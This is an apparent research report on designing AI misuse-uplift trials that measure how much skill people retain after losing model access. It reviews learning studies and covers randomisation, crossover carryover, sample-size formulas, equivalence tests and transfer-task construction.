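Wiles and colleagues conclude that people retain little or no knowledge once they lose access to ChatGPT, but their data support a narrower claim. The five questions covered general points, such as the probability of three heads in a row and how to filter rows in Python. Consultants didn't have to repeat a task, so someone who could now clean a dataset alone might not have scored any higher. They also didn't answer technical questions beforehand, so both groups may have learned something, in similar amounts.

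Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a better-matched test in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. Beginners played the end of a game of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs, and then played two new positions that called for similar strategy. In the first game, 111 people could consult GPT-5.5, which the researchers had told the best next move, and 100 had no AI. The AI group finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the others. In the two later games, which everyone played without AI, the AI group was ahead by 0.25 discs per game, with a 95% interval from −0.58 to 1.09. This interval rules out all but a small average effect in either direction.

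Within the AI group, however, people who did better with the model tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.31 among the 97 who finished every game. One player typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times, won narrowly with 33 discs, and averaged 24 alone. Another asked whether edge squares were usually better than middle ones but never asked for a move. That player lost badly with the model, holding 19 discs, then tied for the best unassisted score in the study with 36. The correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the result comes from a single board game. Still, researchers running a misuse trial should not assume that the participants who did best with a model would remain the most capable after a ban.

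Other studies found no clear lasting effect either. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 148 students, some of whom had an AI tutor for mathematical proofs. The tutor significantly improved homework but had no significant effect on exam scores. Trattner cites a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people while they had it, but they showed no detectable learning or loss of skill afterwards.

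### Gains that outlasted access

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. One group could use AI, and about 70% of that group did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 points above the other group's 56.3%. A week later, it scored 3.9 points above the other group's 50.0%.

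The immediate figure is probably a little too high, because more students in the AI group broke the test's rules. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the rule-breaking accounts for 17% to 22% of the gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but the smaller gain measured then is less certain (p = 0.068, just short of the usual threshold for significance). It's also unclear whether the gain shrank, since the difference between 7.2 and 3.9 points could be due to chance.

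This positive result is in line with other research. Contractor and Reyes compared their estimates with those of 14 other studies of AI and learning, which found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The studies used different tools and comparison groups, so the average is a rough guide to the size of effect to expect and does not predict the result of any one trial.

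Some of the evidence for lasting gains comes from office-type work. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution, with pay that depended on performance. AI raised task scores by 1.24 standard deviations for people with less education and by 0.83 for those with more. When participants answered questions without AI immediately afterwards, the less educated group still showed a gain of 0.17, while the more educated group's gain of 0.07 could be due to chance. Cruces and colleagues call this "carry over" rather than learning, because the test was immediate and posed no new problem. Some participants may simply have remembered the model's diagnosis.

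AI tutoring has produced positive results too, mostly on immediate tests. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 274-person experiment in which people who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes a physics experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which a purpose-built AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes immediate successes in a UK classroom trial, but acknowledges that measuring longer-term effects "will require a different approach".

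An outage at work is a natural removal test, because employees still have customers to serve and do not choose when the tool fails. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant, and included their work during outages. Contractor and Reyes describe the results as consistent with learning. But agents also gain experience on the job, so a researcher who compares them with their own earlier work can attribute to AI skill they would have acquired anyway.

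Prior knowledge may affect who learns. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. If biology worked the same way, novices would keep less than trained people. The Argentine experiment is weak evidence for the opposite, since carry-over was detectable only among people with less education.

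### Losing an old skill and failing to gain a new one

A negative retained gain can mean that people lost a skill they already had or that they learned less than the comparison group. The best-known possible case of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies done without AI. Trattner reports that this rate fell from 28.4% before several medical centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. These doctors already knew how to find adenomas, so if AI caused the fall, it weakened an existing skill.

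The study cannot establish that AI was the cause. It was observational and compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. Patients in the later period might have had fewer adenomas, for example, or doctors might have had less time for each procedure. Researchers could separate such changes from the effect of AI only with a comparable group of doctors who worked without AI throughout.

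Trainees face a different risk, which Ke and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling". A trainee who relies on AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill. But in the hospital experiment by He and colleagues, trainees who practised reading scans with AI did slightly better without it than trainees who practised alone.

The fraction experiments fit neither description well. Adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so a temporary drop in effort more plausibly explains much of that loss. In a misuse trial, a test before practice begins would help distinguish these possibilities. Novices have little skill to lose, so a negative retained gain among them would usually mean that they learned less than the search group. For an experienced programmer or biologist who has relied on a model for a year, the same result could mean that their skill has deteriorated.

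Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT was closer to an account ban than any of these experiments were. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After the ban, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. Cruces and colleagues say the same study found that experienced users' advantage grew after the ban, which is hard to reconcile with the first account. Either way, the ban shows the effect of losing access rather than what people had learned from earlier use.

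### Answers, explanations and time on the task

How people used the AI seems to explain much of the difference between these results. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. Both kinds of user had similar pretest scores. Asking for hints was therefore associated with avoiding a loss, but not with any gain over practising alone.

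Othello players who explained their own thinking in at least 40% of their messages later finished 1.78 discs per game ahead of people who had never had AI. In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues compared people who had asked the model for help with most of the task. Those who spent a long time on the task scored about the same with AI as those who finished quickly, but scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the questions without AI.

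Contractor and Reyes found an even sharper contrast, though in only about six students, who made up 9% of the AI users in a trial of 211 people. These students had AI do the work for them and submitted essays rated 1.50 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, writing without AI, they scored 0.14 standard deviations below the control group. Students who had used AI mainly for explanations still scored above the control group on this later test.

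Since people chose how to use the model, these comparisons may partly reflect curiosity, ability or patience. Li and colleagues adjusted for game skill measured before the AI was available and still found the association with thinking aloud. But they concede that their skill measures barely predicted unassisted scores even among people without AI, so the adjustment does little to rule out these other explanations.

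Experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of use are stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and later test scores rose in four. Three of the increases were modest: 0.18 standard deviations for the Turkish school's GPT Tutor compared with GPT Base, 0.22 for written guidance on how to use the AI, and 0.13 to 0.14 for a requirement to take notes. A structured sequence of prompts produced a much larger increase of 0.78. In the other two experiments, a tutor that guided students step by step did no better than ChatGPT, and written guidance reduced the pasting of questions but did not raise exam scores. How people use AI therefore affects what they learn, but telling them to use it well does not always work.

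AI can also change how long people practise. Contractor and Reyes fixed the study time, and both groups used nearly all of it, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. In the Chinese homework study, the loss was concentrated among the students who finished fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users scored the same. A model may therefore make each hour of practice more productive but still leave people less skilled because they practise for fewer hours. A misuse trial with fixed sessions would miss the effect of shorter practice, while one that lets people stop when they finish would combine both effects.

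### Recall and delay

Trattner notes from earlier learning research that recalling information often improves later performance, even when it makes practice harder. A model that supplies the answer immediately removes the need to recall it. This may be one reason hints did less damage than solutions in the Turkish trial, but the hints also changed how long students had to think and what they saw, so the trial does not isolate recall. Tests are also recall practice. Contractor and Reyes tested everyone on the first day, which may have helped both groups remember the material a week later. Repeated tests in a misuse trial would likewise partly train the participants.

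An immediate test can also mismeasure lasting skill. It may exaggerate a gain if people still remember what the model told them a few minutes earlier, or exaggerate a loss if losing the model briefly discourages them and they recover by the next day. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the losses they found would last for hours or days. They cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI, so not every loss is a brief reaction to the model's removal.

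### How well students and employees stand in for attackers

Fan points out that researchers have measured independent capability only in narrow populations and settings. No participants in these studies were trying to cause harm, and most had little reason to care whether they could repeat the work later. An attacker who expects a ban has a reason to ask for explanations, take notes and practise alone. Liu and colleagues gave their participants no such reason, since they removed the model without warning and did not pay for correct answers. Contractor and Reyes rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets, and Cruces and colleagues paid by performance, and neither team found an average loss. We would expect this pattern if motivation protects learning, but it is weak evidence because the experiments differ in so many other ways.

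Motivation alone does not guarantee learning, either. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to two international contests that prohibit AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with contest qualifiers admitting people who used AI to complement their practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute. People who choose to practise competitive programming are presumably keener than the average student, yet some still seem to have substituted AI for practice. Yao did not assign either style of use, so the programmers who used AI to complement their practice may have been stronger from the start.

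In one respect, employees resemble attackers more than students do. An attacker, like a consultant with a deadline, mainly wants a result, while a student is supposed to be learning. Attackers would therefore tend to delegate work to the model, unless it refuses or makes mistakes that they have to understand and correct. The BCG researchers chose tasks that ChatGPT could not complete by itself, so the consultants had to contribute, but they still did no better than the control group on the later questions.

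The skills differ as well. Fractions, essays and board positions involve no laboratory equipment, and the longest programming task in these studies took 90 minutes. Novices in the Active Site trial had weeks of practice, which would give them much more chance to learn by repetition, with or without a model. Experiments with cybersecurity students are closer to one kind of misuse.

People are also poor judges of what they have kept. Students who used AI in the Turkish trial overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Othello players who had used AI got nearly the same results as the control group when they later played without it, but they rated their own play as more successful than the control group rated its own. Asking participants in a misuse trial whether they could now do the work alone would therefore not replace testing them.

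The average of 0.19 standard deviations may be the most useful number for planning such a trial. Researchers would need about 435 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With groups the size of those in the Active Site trial, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. If people who practise biology or cyber tasks with a model keep about as much as those in the average learning study, most trials of the usual size would show a clear uplift but not whether any of it lasts.

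## Assigning and withdrawing access in a trial

Researchers who want to measure a retained gain must decide who loses the model, when, and whom to compare them with. These choices determine which gains the trial can identify, meaning which it would estimate correctly if it were large enough. Four designs give different answers:

| Design | Retained gain | Access-dependent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, with one unassisted test added | Yes | No |
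| Practice and test access randomised separately | Yes | Yes |
| Crossover, in which each person works with and without AI | No | No |
| Split, in which only some people take an immediate test | Yes, at the later test | Yes, at the immediate test |

### Adding one test without the model

The easiest change to an ordinary uplift trial is to add a session at the end. One group practises with the model and the other with internet search, and then everyone does a new task without AI. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, the difference between the groups on that task estimates the retained gain.

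This design does not identify the access-dependent gain, because nobody has the model at the final test. Subtracting the AI group's unassisted score from its last assisted score would not identify it either, because the unassisted work always comes last. The study that Trattner used as an example has the same flaw.

### Randomising practice and access separately

Randomizing participants twice solves this problem, first to practise with or without the model and then to take the test with or without it. Researchers can use the averages of the four resulting groups to estimate both gains and the interaction between them. If they don't need to measure skill at using AI, they can leave out the group that practises without the model and then gets it at the test. They can still estimate both gains from the other three groups, on the same day and the same task.

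Participants should not learn the result of the second draw until practice is over. Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, call the relevant assumption "no anticipation", which means that people's results do not depend on treatments they will receive later. Someone who knows they will lose the model next week has more reason to learn from it than someone who expects to keep it. If everyone hears the same odds of losing access, the groups have the same reason to prepare.

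If researchers warn participants that they may lose the model, the participants resemble attackers who expect a ban. Otherwise, they resemble attackers whom a ban takes by surprise.

The groups need not be the same size. In the running invented example, people who practised with AI pass the test 60% of the time with AI and 26% without it. About 30 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. Detecting the retained gain takes far more people because it is much smaller, so most participants should take the test without AI.

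### Why a crossover is risky

In a crossover, half the participants work first with AI and then without it, and the other half do the reverse. Comparing each person's results with their own removes differences in ability between people. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* notes that a crossover can in theory match the precision of a two-group trial with half the participants, or fewer if each person's two results are similar.

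Medical researchers use crossovers under strict conditions. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, the patient's condition should be stable and the treatment's effect should disappear soon after it stops. The crossover-trial extension of the *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting standard, recommends a sufficient "washout" between treatments to prevent carryover, in which the first treatment affects results under the second.

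Learning has no washout of this kind. Jiang and Ding warn that carryover from learning can remain even after a washout period. Researchers could wait for participants to forget what they had learned, but that might take months. It would also erase the effect of earlier AI practice on later unassisted work, which is a nuisance in a crossover but is the outcome of interest in a study of lasting skill.

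Suppose 40% of people with AI pass a first task, compared with 8% of people without it. The groups then swap, and on an equally difficult second task, 45% of those who now have AI pass, compared with 26% of those who just lost it. The uplift is 32 percentage points in the first period and 19 in the second, and a standard analysis would report the average, 25.5.

*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that this pooled figure equals the first-period effect plus half the gap in carryover between the two orders. Here, earlier practice with search raised the pass rate with AI by 5 points, from 40% to 45%, while earlier practice with AI raised the pass rate without it by 18 points, from 8% to 26%. The gap is 5 − 18 = −13 points, so the pooled figure is 6.5 points lower than the first-period effect. Internet search looks more effective than it is because people who use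 it second have just practised with a model, so a misuse trial analysed this way would understate the uplift.

Researchers also cannot treat the 13-point fall as the retained gain, because they would need the pass rate of people who practised with search and then worked without AI again. A crossover has no such group, and its data would be the same whether that rate was 13%, 20% or 26%. At 20%, the retained gain is 26 − 20 = 6 points, and the other 7 points of the fall arise because AI now helps practised people by 25 points, less than the 32 it gave beginners. At 13%, the retained gain is 13 points, and at 26% it is zero.

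Jiang and Ding prove that, in general, no unbiased estimate of carryover exists when a trial uses only two orders (AI then no AI, and the reverse) and makes no further assumptions. Carryover can be estimated if the trial adds one group that has AI in both periods and another that has it in neither. In the second period, these four groups are the same as the four groups in a trial that randomises practice and access separately.

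Some researchers test for carryover and pool the two periods if they find none. Liu and Zhang advise against this because the carryover test usually has less power than the test for the treatment effect. In a survey experiment they reanalysed, the smallest treatment effect detectable with 80% power was 0.20 points on a three-point scale, while the smallest detectable carryover gap was 0.34. In calculations based on the same experiment, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect as little as 43% of the time when pooling depended on the carryover test.

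A crossover can still be useful for a simpler question, because its first period is a valid two-group trial whatever happens later. Liu and Zhang also found that pooled results in eight social science papers were fairly robust. The carryover gap averaged about 0.35 times the estimated effect, and a gap of about 1.17 times the effect, on average, would have been needed to remove statistical significance. But the treatment in the survey experiment was a change in question wording, and weeks of practice with a model could leave a much larger gap.

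### Crossovers for experts

One proposal for studying experts is to have each complete one task with internet search and a different but matched task with a model, with half starting in each condition. The case for this design is strong because it compares each expert with themselves. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts, so if experts were instead split into two small groups, the groups could easily differ in skill by chance.

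Experts may also learn less than novices from a single task, because they already know most of what it requires. But many experts who might pose a threat have only a few specific gaps in their knowledge, and a model's answer may fill one permanently. Carryover could then be largest among the people the model helps most. Using a different second task prevents participants from reusing a particular answer, but they can still reuse a general method. Balancing the order evens out fatigue and differences in task difficulty, but does not make carryover equal in both orders.

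A crossover is therefore a reasonable way to test whether a model helps experts while they have access to it, provided that researchers also report the first period separately. It is the wrong design for measuring how much skill the experts would keep after access ends.

Giving everyone a pretest and adjusting for the scores is a safer way to handle differences in ability. If pretest and final scores correlate at 0.7, a trial with this adjustment needs about 51% as many participants as an ordinary two-group trial. A crossover with the same correlation between each person's two results would need only about 15%. Avoiding carryover therefore takes more than three times as many participants as a crossover, which will be hard to achieve where few experts are willing to take part.

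### Testing only some people immediately

Researchers may want to measure both what AI access adds at the end of practice and what people retain weeks later. If everyone is tested at both points, the immediate test gives them more practice, and people who have AI during it also receive more advice. The later result would then reflect the combined effect of the original practice and the immediate test.

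Trattner proposes an optional split of each practice group, in which researchers randomly choose who takes the immediate test. Among the AI-trained people who take it, researchers randomly assign some to use the model and others to work without AI, which identifies the access-dependent gain at that time. Everyone else takes only the delayed test, so the retained gain measured in them is unaffected by the earlier test. If the people who took the immediate test also take the delayed one, researchers can see how much the first test changed the later result.

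The split leaves fewer people for each comparison. Trattner suggests that a smaller study could skip the immediate test and estimate only the delayed effect. It could still measure both gains by giving the model to a few randomly chosen AI-trained participants at the delayed test.

### What can go wrong during the trial

The model may change during the study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, when discussing a cyber study, that they had begun to see many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group can remain fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system. If people practise on different versions at the same time, they no longer all receive the same treatment.

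In a delayed test, participants who get the model back may receive a better version than the one they practised with, which would inflate the access-dependent gain. Practitioners want providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and to label every version clearly. Researchers could also run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider can update it.

Control participants may use AI during practice. One practitioner pointed out that people in an internet-only group can easily find a chatbot, whereas people in a drug trial's control group probably cannot get the drug. Paskov and colleagues list several remedies, including locked-down laptops, blocked websites, monitoring and an "amnesty" period in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Despite the blocks in the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported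 occasionally using AI tools to study. Hong and colleagues found that excluding these four people changed none of the conclusions.

Secret AI use during the unassisted test can distort the results more, particularly if people who practised with AI are more likely to cheat. In the running example, suppose that 10% of the people who practised with AI secretly use the model and do as well as people allowed to have it. Their group's pass rate rises from 26% to 29.4%. If nobody in the search group cheats, the retained gain appears to be 9.4 points instead of 6. Researchers can limit cheating by testing people in person, on study computers and without phones. Paying participants for good results makes their motivation more like an attacker's, but it also gives them more reason to cheat.

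Spillovers happen when people in different groups share what they learn. If someone in the search group copies a method that a friend got from a model, they have in effect practised partly with AI, which tends to shrink the measured retained gain. Researchers can limit spillovers by scheduling the groups at different times or recruiting people who don't know one another. They can also assign whole classes or teams to the same condition, but members of a team tend to get similar results, so each extra member adds less information. If teams have ten members and 5% of the variation in scores is between teams, the trial would need 45% more people than if it assigned people individually.

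Participants also differ in their experience with AI. Random assignment balances this only on average, so small groups can be noticeably uneven. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial in which 40 people spent eight hours testing the security of a practice network. The researchers paired participants mainly by security-testing experience and secondarily by experience with language models, then randomly gave one person in each pair access to a model. Larger trials can group participants by AI experience and randomise within each group. Training everyone to use models, as Active Site did, narrows the differences but could also make control participants better at using AI secretly.

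Disappointment is harder to prevent. People who have just lost a model may put in less effort, which would make the retained gain look too small and the access-dependent gain too large. Researchers cannot hide from participants whether they have AI, but they can warn everyone about the possible loss, pay for good results, record time spent and questions skipped, and offer everyone access after the study. By the end of the Active Site trial, the internet group had become more convinced that models would have helped, but both groups reported similar frustration and effort. This is mildly reassuring about people who never had a model, but nobody in the trial had to give one up.

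### How many people a trial needs

For a pass-or-fail test, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two expected pass rates. The number 7.85 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size.

For the full uplift in the example, the pass rates are 20% and 60%. The bracket is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 and the squared difference is 0.16, so the trial needs about 20 people per group. For the retained gain, the rates are 20% and 26%. The bracket is 0.352 and the squared difference is 0.0036, so the trial needs about 770 people per group. The bracket barely changes, but the difference is less than a sixth as large, and the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting the 9-point interaction in the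 example would take about 815 people in each of four groups.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the 770 to about 1,300. It also suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better benchmark. That range is too high for retained gains if they resemble the average of 0.19 in earlier learning studies. A trial designed to detect 0.35 at the ordinary 5% level would have about 130 people per group and only about a one-in-three chance of detecting 0.19.

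Recruiting on this scale is difficult. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its organisers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", which played the attacker. The teams were spread across four fields and three experimental groups, which left about 44 for each combination.

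### When the difference is not significant

If the true retained gain is 6 points and each group has 100 people, a trial has only about a 17% chance of producing a statistically significant difference. A non-significant result from a trial of this size is therefore almost as likely when people keep 6 points as when they keep nothing.

To show that the retained gain is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. With a margin of 5 points either way, they test the claim that the true gain is at least 5 points and the claim that it is −5 points or lower. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the gain is too small to matter. As Trattner explains, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

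Suppose that 21% of the AI group and 20% of the search group pass without AI. With 1,100 people per group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 4 points. This is inside the margin, so the groups are equivalent by this standard. With 100 people per group, the interval runs from about −8 to 10 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence.

Equivalence tests need large samples. If both groups' true pass rate is 20%, researchers need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. An equivalence test combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain and one to rule out a loss, and a misuse trial may need only the first. If policymakers want to rule out a retained gain of 5 points or more, but don't need to rule out a loss of skill from practicing with AI, about 790 people per group are enough.

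Researchers have to base the margin on a judgement about risk. A 5-point gain might be negligible if few people attempt the task and failure is harmless, but serious if many people try and one success would be a disaster. Researchers must set the margin before they see the results, or they could choose one just wide enough to contain the results.

### People who do not come back

A delayed test loses some participants, and those who return may differ from those who do not. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 26 in the AI group and 20 in the search group could pass without AI. Twenty people in the AI group, none of whom could pass, stay away because the prospect of working without AI discourages them. The pass rate among those who return is 26 out of 80, or 32.5%. If everyone in the search group returns, the retained gain appears to be 12.5 points, about twice the true gain of 6 points.

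Dropout can also make the retained gain look smaller than it is. If 13 of the 26 people who could pass find better-paid work and don't return, the AI group's pass rate falls to 13 out of 87, or 15%, and the retained gain appears to be −5 points. Similar return rates don't rule out these errors, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

Hong and colleagues faced a version of this problem when 25 of their 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. In their main analysis, they counted these people as non-completers, and the AI group's advantage on the task of growing cells was 13.5 points (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 64 in each group, the advantage was 17.2 points (p = 0.025), but this comparison no longer keeps the randomly assigned groups intact.

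Counting absent people as failures makes sense when the outcome is finishing a project, since someone who left did not finish it, but people who skip a test of lasting skill may still have the skill. Researchers can calculate how much the absent people could change the result. If 80 of 100 people return in each group, and 21 of the AI group and 16 of the search group pass, the retained gain among all those assigned could be anywhere from −15 to 25 percentage points. Trattner recommends calculating narrower ranges from stated assumptions about why people left, and reporting how the conclusions change under each assumption.

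Preventing dropout works better than correcting for it later. Researchers can book the final session at enrolment and hold back much of the payment until then. They should also recruit extra people, starting with about 960 per group if they need 770 and expect 80% to return. The extra recruits restore the precision lost to dropout but do not remove the bias it causes.

### A feasible design

A trial on computer-based tasks could measure both gains with about 600 people. Everyone takes a pretest without AI. Researchers then randomise participants within bands of AI experience and subject skill, assigning about 330 to practise with a fixed version of a model and 280 to practise the same tasks with internet search. Researchers tell all participants at the start that they will probably have to work without AI at the end.

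If 80% return for the delayed test, about 260 people from the AI group and 220 from the search group will arrive. A random draw on arrival gives 40 people in the AI group access to the model. Nobody can stay away because they lost the draw, since it happens after they arrive. The other 220 people in the AI group and everyone in the search group take the test without AI, and the difference between these two groups' scores is the retained gain. Within the AI group, the difference in scores between the 40 people with access and the 220 without it is the access-dependent gain.

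With graded scores and a pretest that correlates 0.7 with the final score, this trial would have 80% power to detect a retained gain of 0.19 standard deviations. The 40 people with the model would be enough to detect an access-dependent gain of about 0.35 standard deviations. Researchers should check the assumed correlation of 0.7 in a pilot, because earlier measures of skill barely predicted unassisted scores in the Othello experiment. A pretest that weak would hardly reduce the number of participants needed.

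Laboratory trials are too expensive to run with that many people. If 75 people from each practice group were tested without AI, and the pretest were equally good, a trial could reliably detect only retained gains of about 0.33 standard deviations or more. An unassisted test would still be worth adding, because the confidence interval could rule out a large retained gain, though perhaps not a small one.

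Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should publicly register:

- the main comparison, the score they will use and the dates between which people can take the test
- the significance threshold, the equivalence margin and the reasons for choosing them
- the model version, and what they will do if the provider changes or withdraws it
- the resources that people may use at the test, and how staff will check for hidden AI use
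- a main analysis that keeps everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including people who broke the rules, with a separate analysis of the effect of rule-breaking
- how they will handle missing results, and which assumptions about absent people they will try
- a commitment to report the retained gain as unresolved if its interval supports neither a meaningful difference nor equivalence

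## Building the test taken without the model

People who practised with AI might beat the search group on a familiar task the same afternoon, with their saved files open. A month later, working from memory on an altered task, they might do no better than the search group. Both results would be correct, because the two tests measure different things. Before running a trial, researchers therefore have to decide how much the test should differ from the practice, how long after practice to give it, and what people may use during it.

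### How far the test differs from the practice

Psychologists have argued for a century about how often people apply what they learn to new situations. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame much of the confusion on comparing unlike cases. "Far" transfer can mean applying what was learned to a new subject, in a new place or a year later, and success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another.

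Barnett and Ceci describe nine dimensions along which a test can differ from practice. Three concern what people carry over: the kind of skill, the change in performance that researchers look for, and the demands on memory, such as whether people must think of the right method themselves. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the delay, the purpose of the work, whether people work alone, and the form of the task, such as written or hands-on. They therefore consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Similarly, if people fail a test that changes the subject, the equipment and the room at once, researchers cannot tell which change was responsible.

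Trattner applies the idea to fact-checking by varying mainly the subject and the kind of evidence. The same approach gives near, middle and far versions of two harmless tasks. In the laboratory task, people measure how much food dye a drink contains by comparing it with samples of known strength. In the cyber task, they look for a planted file on a practice range, an isolated network used only for training.

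| Distance | Laboratory task | Cyber task |
|---|---|---|
| Practised task | Measure the dye in one soft drink | Find the file through a weakness in one website |
| Near | A different drink and a different dye | The same kind of weakness in a different website |
| Middle | A cloudy drink, for which the practised method gives a wrong reading | A different kind of weakness in a website |
| Far | Salt in soup, with an unfamiliar instrument | A phone app in place of a website |

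The far versions keep the general strategy, which is comparing an unknown sample with known ones in the laboratory task and looking for something a system's designers overlooked in the cyber task. The room, the delay and the form of the task stay the same at every distance. Testing whether people could work in an improvised laboratory would require a separate comparison that varies the setting.

The test should also include the practised task. *Rethinking Transfer* (Bransford and Schwartz, 1999) notes that some apparent failures of transfer occurred because people had never properly learned the original task. It also describes studies in which two kinds of teaching produced equal results on a memory test but different results on a new problem. In Judd's 1908 experiment on throwing darts at underwater targets, for example, understanding the task helped more than copying a fixed procedure.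 Someone who followed a model's replies line by line might likewise repeat the practised task but fail with the cloudy drink.

Each distance needs several different tasks. If the only task at the middle distance is unusually hard, its difficulty will look like an effect of distance, and testing more people won't correct the error. Trattner suggests rotating matched tasks between practice and test, so that one participant practises on the website that another is tested on.

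Setting the right difficulty is harder for a test of lasting skill than for an ordinary uplift trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. Three of the five people with only the internet finished within two attempts, with some expert help when they got stuck. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift, and they recommend tasks that almost nobody in a control group can complete.

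That advice suits a test with the model. On a test without the model, a task that hard could leave almost everyone in both groups scoring zero, which would hide any difference in skill. It would help to follow another of their recommendations for future studies, which is to divide the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. Researchers could then see which parts each person can do.

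### How long people should wait

An immediate test measures what people can do on the day they lose access, but it also picks up details they will have forgotten by the next morning. A test after 7 to 14 days, the interval Trattner gives as an example, excludes most of those details and represents an attacker who is ready to act soon after a ban. Trattner warns that a one-week test cannot establish effects that last for months. Only a test after several months can show whether a model withdrawn in spring would still affect what people can do in autumn.

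Research on skill decay, the loss of skill through lack of use, gives a rough idea of what to expect. The best-known meta-analysis, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), combined 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarises its findings. Performance hardly changed within a day but fell by 1.40 standard deviations after more than a year without use. The average fall was 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks, such as problem-solving and decision-making, and 0.75 for physical tasks, which depend on strength and coordination.

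A later meta-analysis of workplace-relevant training by Wang and colleagues (2013) found a difference in the same direction. According to Tatel, performance fell by 0.35 standard deviations on tasks with high cognitive and low physical demands and rose by 0.23 on tasks with the opposite profile. Wang's dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found more decay on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps and a clear end, as in much laboratory work. Arthur and colleagues had found less decay on such tasks, possibly because most of the open-ended tasks in their data were also cognitive. The gap between physical and cognitive tasks could likewise be due to some other difference between the tasks, since it too comes from comparing different studies.

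Both meta-analyses had little evidence on long delays. About half of the results in the 1998 analysis came from tests within a week, and Wang and colleagues had none from beyond 180 days. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which develops Tatel's dissertation, covers 457 reports, many with longer delays. It estimates that people who do not use a skill lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. These figures apply to skills with a physical component, not to remembering which step comes next or how to attack a computer network. The older comparisons suggest that such knowledge fades faster.

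The same analysis found that the loss of accuracy grows by about 0.08 standard deviations a month. At that pace it would grow by about half a standard deviation in six months but by only 0.04 in two weeks, which no uplift trial of the usual size could detect. A test after two weeks would therefore reveal little about how long a manual skill lasts. These figures measure how far people fall from their own earlier level. The search group forgets too, so the retained gain shrinks only if the AI group loses more.

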